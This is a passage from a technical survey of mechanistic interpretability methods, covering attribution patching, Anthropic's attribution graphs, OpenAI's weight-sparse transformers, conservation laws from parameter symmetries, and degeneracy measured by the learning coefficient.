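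Here a is the original activation, a′ is the activation we would patch in, and L is the score, such as the logit difference. The last term is the gradient, which measures how fast L changes with a. If patching would change an activation from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. For a connection, the first term is the change in the earlier component's output, and the gradient is taken at the later component's input.

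Two forward runs give every a and a′, and one backward pass gives every gradient. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward run, so the whole procedure takes roughly as much as four forward runs, compared with 32,000 for ACDC.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that attribution patching, even though it relies on estimates, recovered known circuits better on average than ACDC and the other methods they tested. But researchers had found those circuits by hand, and Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones, so a method that disagrees with them could be right.

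The estimate fails when the score changes nonlinearly. Suppose a head puts 99.9 percent of its attention on one token. Small changes to its input barely move the attention, so the gradient is close to zero and the head looks unimportant. A full patch might still move all the attention elsewhere and change the answer. Using KL divergence as the score causes a similar problem. The divergence between the model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero and every connection looks unimportant. Researchers have to use something like the logit difference instead.

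Kramár and colleagues identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, and their modified version, AtP*, reduces both. They also provide a way to bound the probability that AtP* still misses a component. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes another remedy, which integrates gradients instead of using the gradient at a single point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposed a second-order correction, which accounts for changes in the gradient.

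None of these methods guarantees the smallest possible circuit, which is hard to find. They also don't show what the heads and MLPs in the circuit do, and many of these components are polysemantic.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs use features as the units instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced them and applied them to an 18-layer test model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The graph for a prompt shows which features were active, how strongly each one influenced the others, and how they led to the next token.

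The features come from a transcoder. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP, but Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

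In this formula, x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, z holds the feature activations, and ŷ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. That isn't good enough for explaining particular outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues build a separate, corrected version for each prompt. They add the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output at every layer and position. They also freeze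 the attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep activations to a standard size.

The corrected model matches the original's output on that prompt exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. A large error node means that the graph leaves much of the computation at that point unexplained.

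Freezing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. A connection's strength is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the strengths of all connections into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. But the graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a pruning program scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and drops the weakest. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by 20 percent. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes.

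A person then groups similar features, labels the groups and tests the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model. The graph for "36+59=" in Haiku has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column and kept the original tens digit. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 we would expect by the same reasoning.

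The Anthropic team reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and its published examples are among the successes. The team estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Training the transcoder takes a lot of extra work, but researchers do it only once per model and can then make graphs for as many prompts as they like. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models.

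Some of the failures come directly from the frozen attention. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts Sally. The graph traces this to the earlier occurrence of Sally but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The older account of induction heads does explain that, so on this prompt the newer method explains less. Error nodes caused a different failure when Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

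Even a readable graph might describe the replacement model better than it describes the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. This is a good reason to treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention, as Ameisen and colleagues do.

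### Training a network to have small circuits

All these methods look for small circuits in networks whose training did nothing to encourage them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained networks in which nearly all the weights are zero. Training starts with a normal dense network. After each step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on, until about one weight in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

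Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they used gradient descent to find which neurons and channels they could fix at their average values while the model still reached a target level of performance. On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

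The quote-closing circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects opening quotes, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. This account includes the MLP, unlike the account of the indirect-object circuit.

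Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model omit a closing bracket, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. A short description that predicts an unexpected failure, even in a different kind of network, is some of the best evidence there could be for this approach.

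Making a model of a given size sparser makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model can recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models, and hope at most to reach the level of GPT-3.

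They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the wrong quote mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. If bridges work on larger models, people could use a dense model and read its sparse counterpart, but these two experiments are preliminary.

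A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. This brings circuit research close to the exhaustive reading it was meant to avoid, since one could imagine going through every nonzero weight in a sparse enough network.

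### One behaviour at a time

The obvious objection is that a circuit explains one behaviour on one sample of inputs, so researchers have to start again for the next behaviour. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had chosen for their apparent simplicity. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take one person about 40 working years, and nobody has a list of a language model's behaviours.

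The circuits also overlap. The four main components of the quote-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Someone who knows the circuit knows what those components do when the model closes a string, but the other 32 connections presumably serve other purposes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* points out that the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

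One reply is that researchers will learn to recognise common patterns, just as an engineer doesn't have to work out every amplifier from scratch. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense models of all sizes share such patterns, and other researchers have compared circuits across model families. The indirect-object circuit partly supports this reply, because it contains induction heads that researchers already knew from simpler models. But these heads had an unfamiliar function there, so anyone who assumed they were copying the next token as usual would have misunderstood the circuit.

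Attribution graphs offer another way to reuse work. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so in principle one could read them once instead of building a separate graph each time. In practice, millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs that are never active together have large weights between them, which have no effect on what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues got around this for two-digit addition by keeping only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they extended the account of 36 + 59 to addition in general. For addition, this answers the complaint that a graph covers only one prompt, but most other subjects have no complete list of problems to run. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together helps, but it can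 hide a feature that suppresses another, because the two are rarely active together.

Automation could also reduce the researcher-days needed. ACDC and attribution patching already find the components automatically, and Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretation has struggled mainly because the parts weren't simple enough to interpret. Work on addition suggests that labelling will remain difficult even with better parts. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 plus 9", because they had judged it by the texts on which it was active. They could correct the mistake by checking every possible sum, but there is no equivalent check for a feature that seems to be about refusing harmful requests.

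The most practical reply is to explain fewer behaviours. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take much less work than explaining a frontier model on everything it might read. The approach makes good sense for a developer who has seen a model deceive someone and wants to know how it happened. Ruling out deception in general would require a sample that included every way the model might deceive, and researchers would have to be sure that no other components could produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 Small only because they ablated the heads they thought were solely responsible for the behaviour they were studying.

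## The view that invariants are enough: quantities conserved during training

A circuit gives a short account of a network by leaving most of it out. Physics has another way to describe a large system briefly, which is to find a quantity that stays constant. A cylinder of gas contains far too many molecules to track one by one, but we can predict a lot about its behavior from its total energy, a single number that stays the same as long as nothing enters or leaves. In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that quantities like this come from symmetries. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics are the same at all times, and angular momentum because they are the same in all directions.

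Neural networks have continuous parameter symmetries, meaning that their parameters can be varied continuously in certain ways without changing the functions they compute. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys several attempts to derive conserved quantities from these symmetries by analogy with Noether's theorem, with training in the role of time. If the analogy held fully, a few conserved quantities might be enough to characterise a network with billions of parameters, without reading each one.

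### A single neuron

Consider a network with one neuron, whose output on the input x is w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). Multiplying by a positive number a before the ReLU has the same effect as multiplying after it. We can therefore multiply w₁ by a and divide w₂ by a without changing the output on any input, so the loss L doesn't change either:

$$L(a w_1,\; w_2/a) = L(w_1, w_2)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to a, and then setting a = 1, gives

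$$w_1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} - w_2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 0$$

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which each weight changes at the rate −∂L/∂w. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_1^2 - w_2^2\right) = -2\left(w_1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} - w_2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}\right) = 0$$

so w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value throughout training. The derivation doesn't mention the training data. The same quantity stays constant whatever the network learns, which is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to find out from it what the network has learned.

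As with the earlier two-parameter network, equivalent networks can have different conserved values. The value is 3 when w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and −3 when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, although both networks double every positive input. Networks with the same value can also behave differently. The network with w₁ = √3 and w₂ = 0 also has the value 3, but its output is always zero.

The conserved value does help determine which of many equivalent networks training will reach. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, work this out for a version without the ReLU that learns to multiply its input by a positive number α. If both weights start out positive, the conserved value is h, and training converges, then the first weight ends at

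$$w_1 = \sqrt{\frac{h + \sqrt{h^2 + 4\alpha^2}}{2}}$$

and the second at α/w₁. For α = 6, a network that starts with h = 5 ends with weights of 3 and 2, and one that starts with h = −5 ends with 2 and 3. Both multiply by 6.

### How many laws there are

In 2023, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré showed in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* how to count the conservation laws of a given architecture, meaning the quantities that stay constant during training for every dataset and every starting point. The square of a conserved quantity is also conserved but adds no information, so they count laws as independent only if their gradients are linearly independent.

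A conserved quantity must stay constant along every direction in which some training example could push the parameters. If the network has D parameters and these directions span k dimensions, there can be at most D − k independent conserved quantities.

The true number of independent conservation laws may be lower, because alternating between two training directions can shift the parameters in a new direction. Similarly, a car can't slide sideways, but a driver can move it sideways into a parking space by combining moves it can make. Mathematicians calculate the new direction with an operation called the Lie bracket. Marcotte and colleagues add these new directions to the list and repeat until no more appear. If the final list spans k′ dimensions, and k′ is the same at all nearby points, there are exactly D − k′ independent laws in that neighbourhood.

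A two-layer linear network with two 2 × 2 matrices, U and V, and output UVᵀx has eight parameters. Training examples move these parameters in four independent directions, and the Lie brackets add a fifth. That leaves three conservation laws, one fewer than the first four directions alone would allow.

Nguyen and Montúfar use this network to show where the analogy with Noether's theorem fails. The network has four independent continuous symmetries but only three conservation laws. A symmetry yields a law only if it moves the parameters in the direction of steepest increase of some function. One of the four symmetries rotates U and V together, and a full turn returns the parameters to their starting values. No function can increase all the way round a circle and return to its original value, so this rotation doesn't give a law. When the network learns to scale its inputs by a fixed factor,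 the three laws determine how strongly each final matrix stretches its inputs, but leave a one-dimensional family of possible solutions.

Zhao and colleagues left open whether every conserved quantity comes from a known symmetry. Nguyen and Montúfar later proved that every conserved quantity has a matching symmetry of the loss, at least for small changes, though that symmetry may not be a known one.

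Marcotte and colleagues also proved that the known laws were complete for two-layer linear networks, outside some degenerate cases, and for two-layer ReLU networks without biases. In the ReLU networks, each hidden neuron has one law, which conserves the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights. Such a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 outputs therefore has two million weights and exactly 1,000 laws. They had no proof for deeper networks, but they checked a sample of small ones numerically and found no further laws.

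### Laws for transformers

*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extended the analysis to transformers and to ResNets, image networks in which each block adds its output to its input. This addition, called a skip connection, doesn't affect a block's conservation laws, because adding the input doesn't change how the output depends on the parameters.

Let Q and K (query and key) be the two matrices that determine where an attention head attends, and V and O (value and output) the two that determine what it copies. The head's behaviour depends only on the products QᵀK and VᵀO, so one can change Q and K together, or V and O together, as long as the products stay the same. The corresponding conserved quantities are

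$$QQ^\top - KK^\top \quad\text{and}\quad VV^\top - OO^\top$$

which are matrix versions of w₁² − w₂². Marcotte and colleagues proved that a layer with one head has no other laws. Nguyen and Montúfar have since proved the equivalent for layers with several heads, including grouped-query attention, a common design in which several heads share the same keys and values. Both results exclude some degenerate parameter settings.

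The final layer of a classifier has another kind of conserved quantity. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the sum of the weights from each input unit to all the outputs stays constant during training.

A law connecting different parts of a network would be more interesting for interpretation. Marcotte and colleagues found that the laws involving only one block's parameters are the same laws that block would have on its own. For ResNets, they also proved, under some technical conditions, that no law links two consecutive layers on either side of a skip connection. In a numerical search of networks with two blocks, they found no additional laws, except when the input was a single number. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small works because heads in different layers pass information to one another, and laws that compare matrices within a single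 head don't describe that process. The analysis also omits normalisation layers, which real transformers have.

The laws are also too numerous to be a short summary. Each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads has four 64-by-768 matrices, Q, K, V and O. QQᵀ − KKᵀ is a symmetric 64-by-64 matrix, so it contains 2,080 independent numbers, and VVᵀ − OOᵀ contains another 2,080. Even without biases, that makes about 599,000 conserved numbers for the attention heads alone.

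Reading the invariants, QᵀK and VᵀO, is a sensible way to study a head, since equivalent heads share them. Wang and colleagues did this when they checked that the name movers copy names. But it saves very little reading. The symmetries account for 8,192 of each head's 196,608 parameters, so removing all of this redundancy would still leave about 96 percent of the attention parameters.

### What happens in real training

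Real training takes steps of finite size. Suppose the step size is τ and the gradients for the two weights of our single neuron are g₁ and g₂. After one step, w₁² − w₂² has changed by

$$-2\tau\,(w_1 g_1 - w_2 g_2) + \tau^2\,(g_1^2 - g_2^2)$$

The first term is zero because of the symmetry, but the second usually isn't. For example, let the weights be 2 and 1, the input 1, the target 6 and the loss half the squared error. The gradients are −4 and −8, so a step of size 0.01 changes the weights to 2.04 and 1.08, and the conserved value falls from 3 to 2.9952.

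Each step's error is proportional to τ², so halving the step size and taking twice as many steps halves the total drift. Marcotte and colleagues proved that, if the gradients don't grow too large, a general bound of this form holds for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. They trained a ResNet on small images at several learning rates and a transformer on film reviews. In both cases the drift grew with the square of the step size, as predicted, but the ResNet runs lasted only 50 steps. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the attention laws through much longer training of a language model. The laws could hold approximately while the model learned, but for some groups of parameters they held less accurately as training continued.

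Weight decay does more damage. It pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ, in addition to the usual gradient, and for the single neuron this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_1^2 - w_2^2\right) = -2\lambda\left(w_1^2 - w_2^2\right)$$

With weight decay, the value shrinks exponentially instead of staying constant. One can still predict it at any time from its starting value, and Marcotte and colleagues proved that conservation laws for gradient flow can in general be adjusted for weight decay in this way. But the value approaches zero wherever it starts, so it becomes harder to use it to distinguish networks that started with values of 3 and −3.

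Changing the training algorithm can remove the conservation laws. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar algorithm, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam in which every parameter moves at the same speed and only the sign of its gradient matters. In numerical tests, they found no conservation laws for attention layers or two-layer linear networks, except when the network has just two single-number weights, in which case |w₁| − |w₂| stays constant.

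### Are the conserved values worth knowing?

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, considers these quantities "mostly boring" for interpretation, and would even if training conserved them exactly. A symmetry gives a direction in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. Training therefore doesn't push the parameters along that direction, and the conserved quantity depends only on where they started. In physics, a ball of gas with a lot of energy and angular momentum behaves very differently from one with little of either, but two networks related by a parameter symmetry behave identically, however much their conserved values differ. He allows that the values could help with bookkeeping in calculations about how networks learn.

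This argument is hard to fault for symmetries built into the architecture, but the starting point does affect learning. If we divide w₁ by 100 and multiply w₂ by 100, the network's function stays the same, but the gradient for w₁ becomes 100 times larger and the gradient for w₂ 100 times smaller. This is a good reason for engineers to consider the relative sizes of the weights when initialising a network. For interpreting the finished network, the example mainly shows that the size of a single weight can be misleading, because a neuron can make the same contribution with a large incoming weight or a small one.

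One reply to Bushnaq describes symmetries that depend on what the network has learned. A dead neuron's input to the ReLU is negative on all the data, so its output is always zero and its outgoing weights could have any values without affecting the result. Other neurons are always active, so the ReLU never changes their input. A layer made up entirely of such neurons is linear, and one can mix its neurons in any reversible way if the next layer's weights undo the mixing. A third symmetry can arise because a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. If two neighbouring pieces happen to have the same slope, the bend between them disappears, and the neuron responsible for it can shift its position slightly without any effect.

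These symmetries are more informative, because they show that the network is using less of its capacity than its parameter count suggests. Researchers could delete the dead neurons and merge the linear ones. However, they learn this from the existence of the symmetry, not from the conserved value. While a neuron is dead, its gradients are zero, so without weight decay its weights keep the values they had when it died. Those values are conserved quantities, but they don't affect what the network does with the data. Researchers also need to run the network on data to find a dead neuron, but not to find the built-in symmetries. Measuring how many directions of this kind a solution has is more promising, and the learning coefficient is one way to do it.

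Another reply is based on a symmetry that exists before training. With the usual random initial weights, rotating the list of numbers a layer computes before its nonlinearity gives a list that was equally likely to occur. This is a symmetry of the population of possible networks, and training breaks it by favouring some directions. Wide layers have a great many such rotations, which makes the mathematics of untrained networks much simpler. The hope is that partly trained networks keep approximate symmetries of this kind, and that these come with more meaningful conserved quantities. Nobody in the discussion could name such a quantity, so for now this is only a research direction.

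### Conserved quantities in networks trained on physics

There are networks from which researchers have read real conservation laws, but these are laws about the data. Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, trained a network to judge whether two observers in relative motion were describing the same event. Each observer reports a time and three coordinates, and the reports differ even when the event is the same. The network consists of two identical copies with shared weights. Each copy reduces one observer's report to a single number f, and the network compares the two numbers:

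$$F(x, x') = \text{sigmoid}\left(w\,\big(f(x) - f(x')\big)^2 + b\right)$$

Everything the network uses in the comparison has to pass through one neuron in each copy, so the best strategy is to compute a quantity that both observers agree on.

After training on 50,000 matching pairs and as many mismatched ones, the network was right about 92 percent of the time on new pairs. Wetzel and colleagues then looked for a formula for f. Linear formulas explained almost none of the variation in its value, while a quadratic one explained 99 percent. With the small terms left out, it was

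$$f \approx 88\,(-t^2 + x^2 + y^2 + z^2) - 60$$

The expression in brackets is the spacetime interval, which in special relativity is the same for all such observers. When every event in the training data had the same interval, accuracy dropped to 57 percent, close to guessing. This suggests that there was no second invariant, although a network too weak to learn one would also have failed.

Wetzel and colleagues used the same method on a particle orbiting a fixed mass. The network had to decide whether two measurements of position and velocity came from the same orbit, and its neuron computed the angular momentum. When all the orbits had the same angular momentum, the network still got 99 percent of the pairs right, but no polynomial clearly fitted the neuron's values. They compared these values with known conserved quantities and found a strong correlation with the energy. The formula for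 energy includes 1/r, where r is the distance from the centre, so they added 1/r to the inputs and could then recover the formula. Without already knowing the formula, they might well have failed to find it.

Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, set out to remove this dependence on known answers. A neuron that has learned a quantity g may store a distorted version of it, f = φ(g), where φ is some unknown reversible function. By the chain rule,

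$$\nabla f = \varphi'(g)\,\nabla g$$

so the gradients of f and g lie along the same line at every input, however φ stretches the values. The method measures the direction of the neuron's gradient at many inputs. A genetic algorithm then combines and mutates formulas until it finds simple ones whose gradients have nearly the same directions.

In all 12 of their experiments, Patel and Wetzel obtained a formula that matched the known one. The quantities included the energy of several oscillating systems and the trace and determinant of matrices. Each search produced a list of formulas of increasing complexity, and they reported the one closest to the right answer, so the test relied partly on already knowing that answer. The error often dropped most sharply at the right formula, which would give a researcher some guidance on a new problem. But in one experiment the list also included a different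 formula that agreed with the correct one only approximately.

These results do support the idea that one can learn something important about a network without reading its parameters. The researchers found out what a neuron represented without examining any weights, although their formulas don't explain how the earlier layers compute it. But the formulas are unrelated to w₁² − w₂². The spacetime interval stays the same when the observer changes, and angular momentum stays the same as the particle moves, whether or not anyone trains a network.

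The same method also seems hard to apply to a language model. The physics experiments needed training pairs that shared the quantity in question, so the researchers had to know which observations belonged together. One could pair sentences with the same meaning, but there is no reason to expect a single number to capture what they share. The physicists also gave their network a one-neuron bottleneck, whereas a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions at every position and may store many features in superposition. Wetzel and colleagues acknowledge that physics has a special advantage, because centuries of work have produced equations to check a network against. There are no such equations for a feature like sarcasm, so even if a single neuron tracked it perfectly, a search through short formulas would probably find no match.

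## Counting the parameters that matter

A network with dead neurons has fewer working parameters than its file contains. Researchers call a network degenerate when its parameters can move in some direction without changing the loss, and more degenerate the more of these free directions it has. To shorten the description of a degenerate network, one could rewrite the network to remove the free directions, or count the directions that aren't free and use the count as a measure of how complicated the solution is.

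### Three sources of degeneracy

Some free directions come from the architecture, such as the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU neuron. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) described three other sources, which depend on what the network has learned, and they don't expect the list to be complete.

The first is activations that span few dimensions. Suppose that, on all the training data, neuron 3's activation equals neuron 1's plus neuron 2's. For any neuron in the next layer, we can then add 5 to its weights from neurons 1 and 2 and subtract 5 from its weight from neuron 3 without changing its total input on that data. If the next layer has 1,000 neurons, this one relation gives 1,000 free directions.

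Degeneracy can also come from the later layers, when the gradients they pass back span few dimensions. If the later layers respond only to the difference between two neurons, raising both by the same amount doesn't affect the output, so we can change the weights into both neurons together. But a gradient describes only very small changes, so the loss may still rise along such a direction, perhaps as the fourth power of the distance.

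The last source of free directions is groups of ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs. We can mix these neurons with positive weights as long as the next layer undoes the mixing. Ten such neurons can have 100 free directions, whereas ten neurons that all switch differently have only the ten rescalings. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom.

In real networks these relationships hold only approximately, and only on the data someone has checked. A weight that looks free on the training data could affect the output on an unusual input. Weight decay helps a little by pushing weights towards zero if they make no difference during training.

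### Rewriting the network without them

If free directions obscure what a network is doing, a version without them ought to be easier to read. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested this idea with a change of basis, which describes a layer's activations by a new set of directions in place of the individual neurons. Their method works as follows:

1. Record each layer's activations over a dataset and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the rest so that they all vary equally.
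2. Start at the layer nearest the output and work backwards. On every input, calculate how strongly each feature of the next layer responds to each direction in the current one.
3. Rotate the axes to line up with the directions that have the strongest effects on the next layer, drop those with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The first step removes degeneracy in the activations by dropping directions, and the last step does the same for the gradients. The method doesn't deal with synchronised neurons. The researchers then measured how strongly the remaining features in neighbouring layers influenced one another, hoping to find only a few strong connections.

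This worked fairly well on small networks. In the middle layer of five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the researchers counted about 14 principal components that seemed irrelevant to the output, but only three such features in the new basis. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new basis consistently needed fewer connections to preserve accuracy. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer. When the researchers replaced the activation along one of these directions with its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. The rise shows that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. It doesn't mean the network itself improved, because the replacement gave it part of the answer.

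The method didn't work well on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others Bushnaq and colleagues looked at had no clear meaning. They could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections, but this caused what they call a relatively large increase in loss, and ordinary principal components did nearly as well. The connections were somewhat sparser in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, but its features were also no more interpretable than principal components.

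Superposition could explain the failure. A change of basis can't produce more directions than the layer has dimensions, and the researchers had deliberately assumed that features don't outnumber dimensions. They found sparse autoencoder features, which can outnumber the layer's dimensions, easier to interpret. Several of the researchers later worked on parameter decomposition, which doesn't have this limit.

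### The learning coefficient

Counting free directions is harder than it sounds, because many directions are neither free nor fixed. If the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance, a parameter can move quite far before the change matters. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameters can give the same predictions, deals with this by measuring volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume behaves like

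$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

where C is a constant and m is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. Each parameter contributes a half. In general, N parameters that all raise the loss quadratically give λ = N/2, which is why researchers treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

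Now take w₁²·w₂². This is the squared error of a network with output w₂w₁x when the input is 1 and the right answer is 0. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minimum is a cross instead of a point. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is

$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1/\varepsilon)\Big)$$

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The network has two parameters but effectively only one. When ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 and the cross-shaped region by a factor of only about 7. Curvature would give the wrong answer here. At the centre of the cross, the loss has no curvature in any direction, so a count of curved directions would be zero.

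The theory also predicts which solutions a Bayesian learner will prefer. With n examples, the learner puts most of its probability on parameters with loss within roughly 1/n of the minimum, and the volume of that region is about n^−λ. With a million examples, and other things equal, a solution with λ = 9 is a million times more probable than an equally accurate one with λ = 10. But developers train networks by gradient descent, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that these models are best understood under Bayesian learning.

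### Why coordinates don't matter

Suppose we measure w₁ in units ten times as large. The disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but the area is still proportional to ε, so λ is still 1. Near a given point, any smooth, reversible change of coordinates scales volumes by factors between two positive constants, which can change C but not the exponent. Curvature, however, depends on the coordinates, and the same change of units multiplies the curvature along w₁ by 100.

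Networks related by a rescaling or rotation of their parameters therefore have the same λ, but networks that compute the same function for other reasons may not. For example, a network with output w₁w₂²x outputs zero on every input if either weight is zero. If the correct output is always zero, the loss near w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 is roughly w₁², so λ = 1/2. Near w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, the loss is roughly w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4. λ therefore depends on where a solution lies in parameter space, not just on the function it computes.

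### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a version restricted to the neighbourhood of the trained weights w*, which researchers estimate by sampling. They draw parameter settings w with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\tau L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Big)$$

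The first term favours low loss, more strongly the larger τ is, and the second keeps the samples near w*. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, resembles ordinary training with two additions. Each step adds random noise and a pull back towards w*. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by τ:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \tau\,\big(\text{average of } L(w) - L(w^*)\big)$$

With a single parameter, a loss of w² and a negligible pull, the average loss is 1/(2τ), so the estimate is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the estimate is 1/4.

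The loss is a problem for interpretation because two different functions can have the same average loss, and because trained networks usually aren't at an exact minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore proposed a "behavioural loss", which measures how far the altered network's outputs are from the original network's. It is zero only when the two networks agree on all the data, and the trained weights are always at a minimum of this loss.

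Another proposal is to stop at a finite ε, because two networks that differ only by a little noise should count as the same. The coefficient then depends on ε. For a loss of 0.01w² + w⁴, it is about 1/4 at losses well above 0.0002, where the w⁴ term dominates, and 1/2 at losses well below that. How to choose ε is an open problem. One suggestion is to base it on how much networks trained from different random starts vary.

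### Stages of training

The coefficient's first major use in interpretation was to divide training into stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked it through the training of small transformers, including a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. Most of the stages identified from changes in λ coincided with interpretable changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour. However, Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have matched these changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition.

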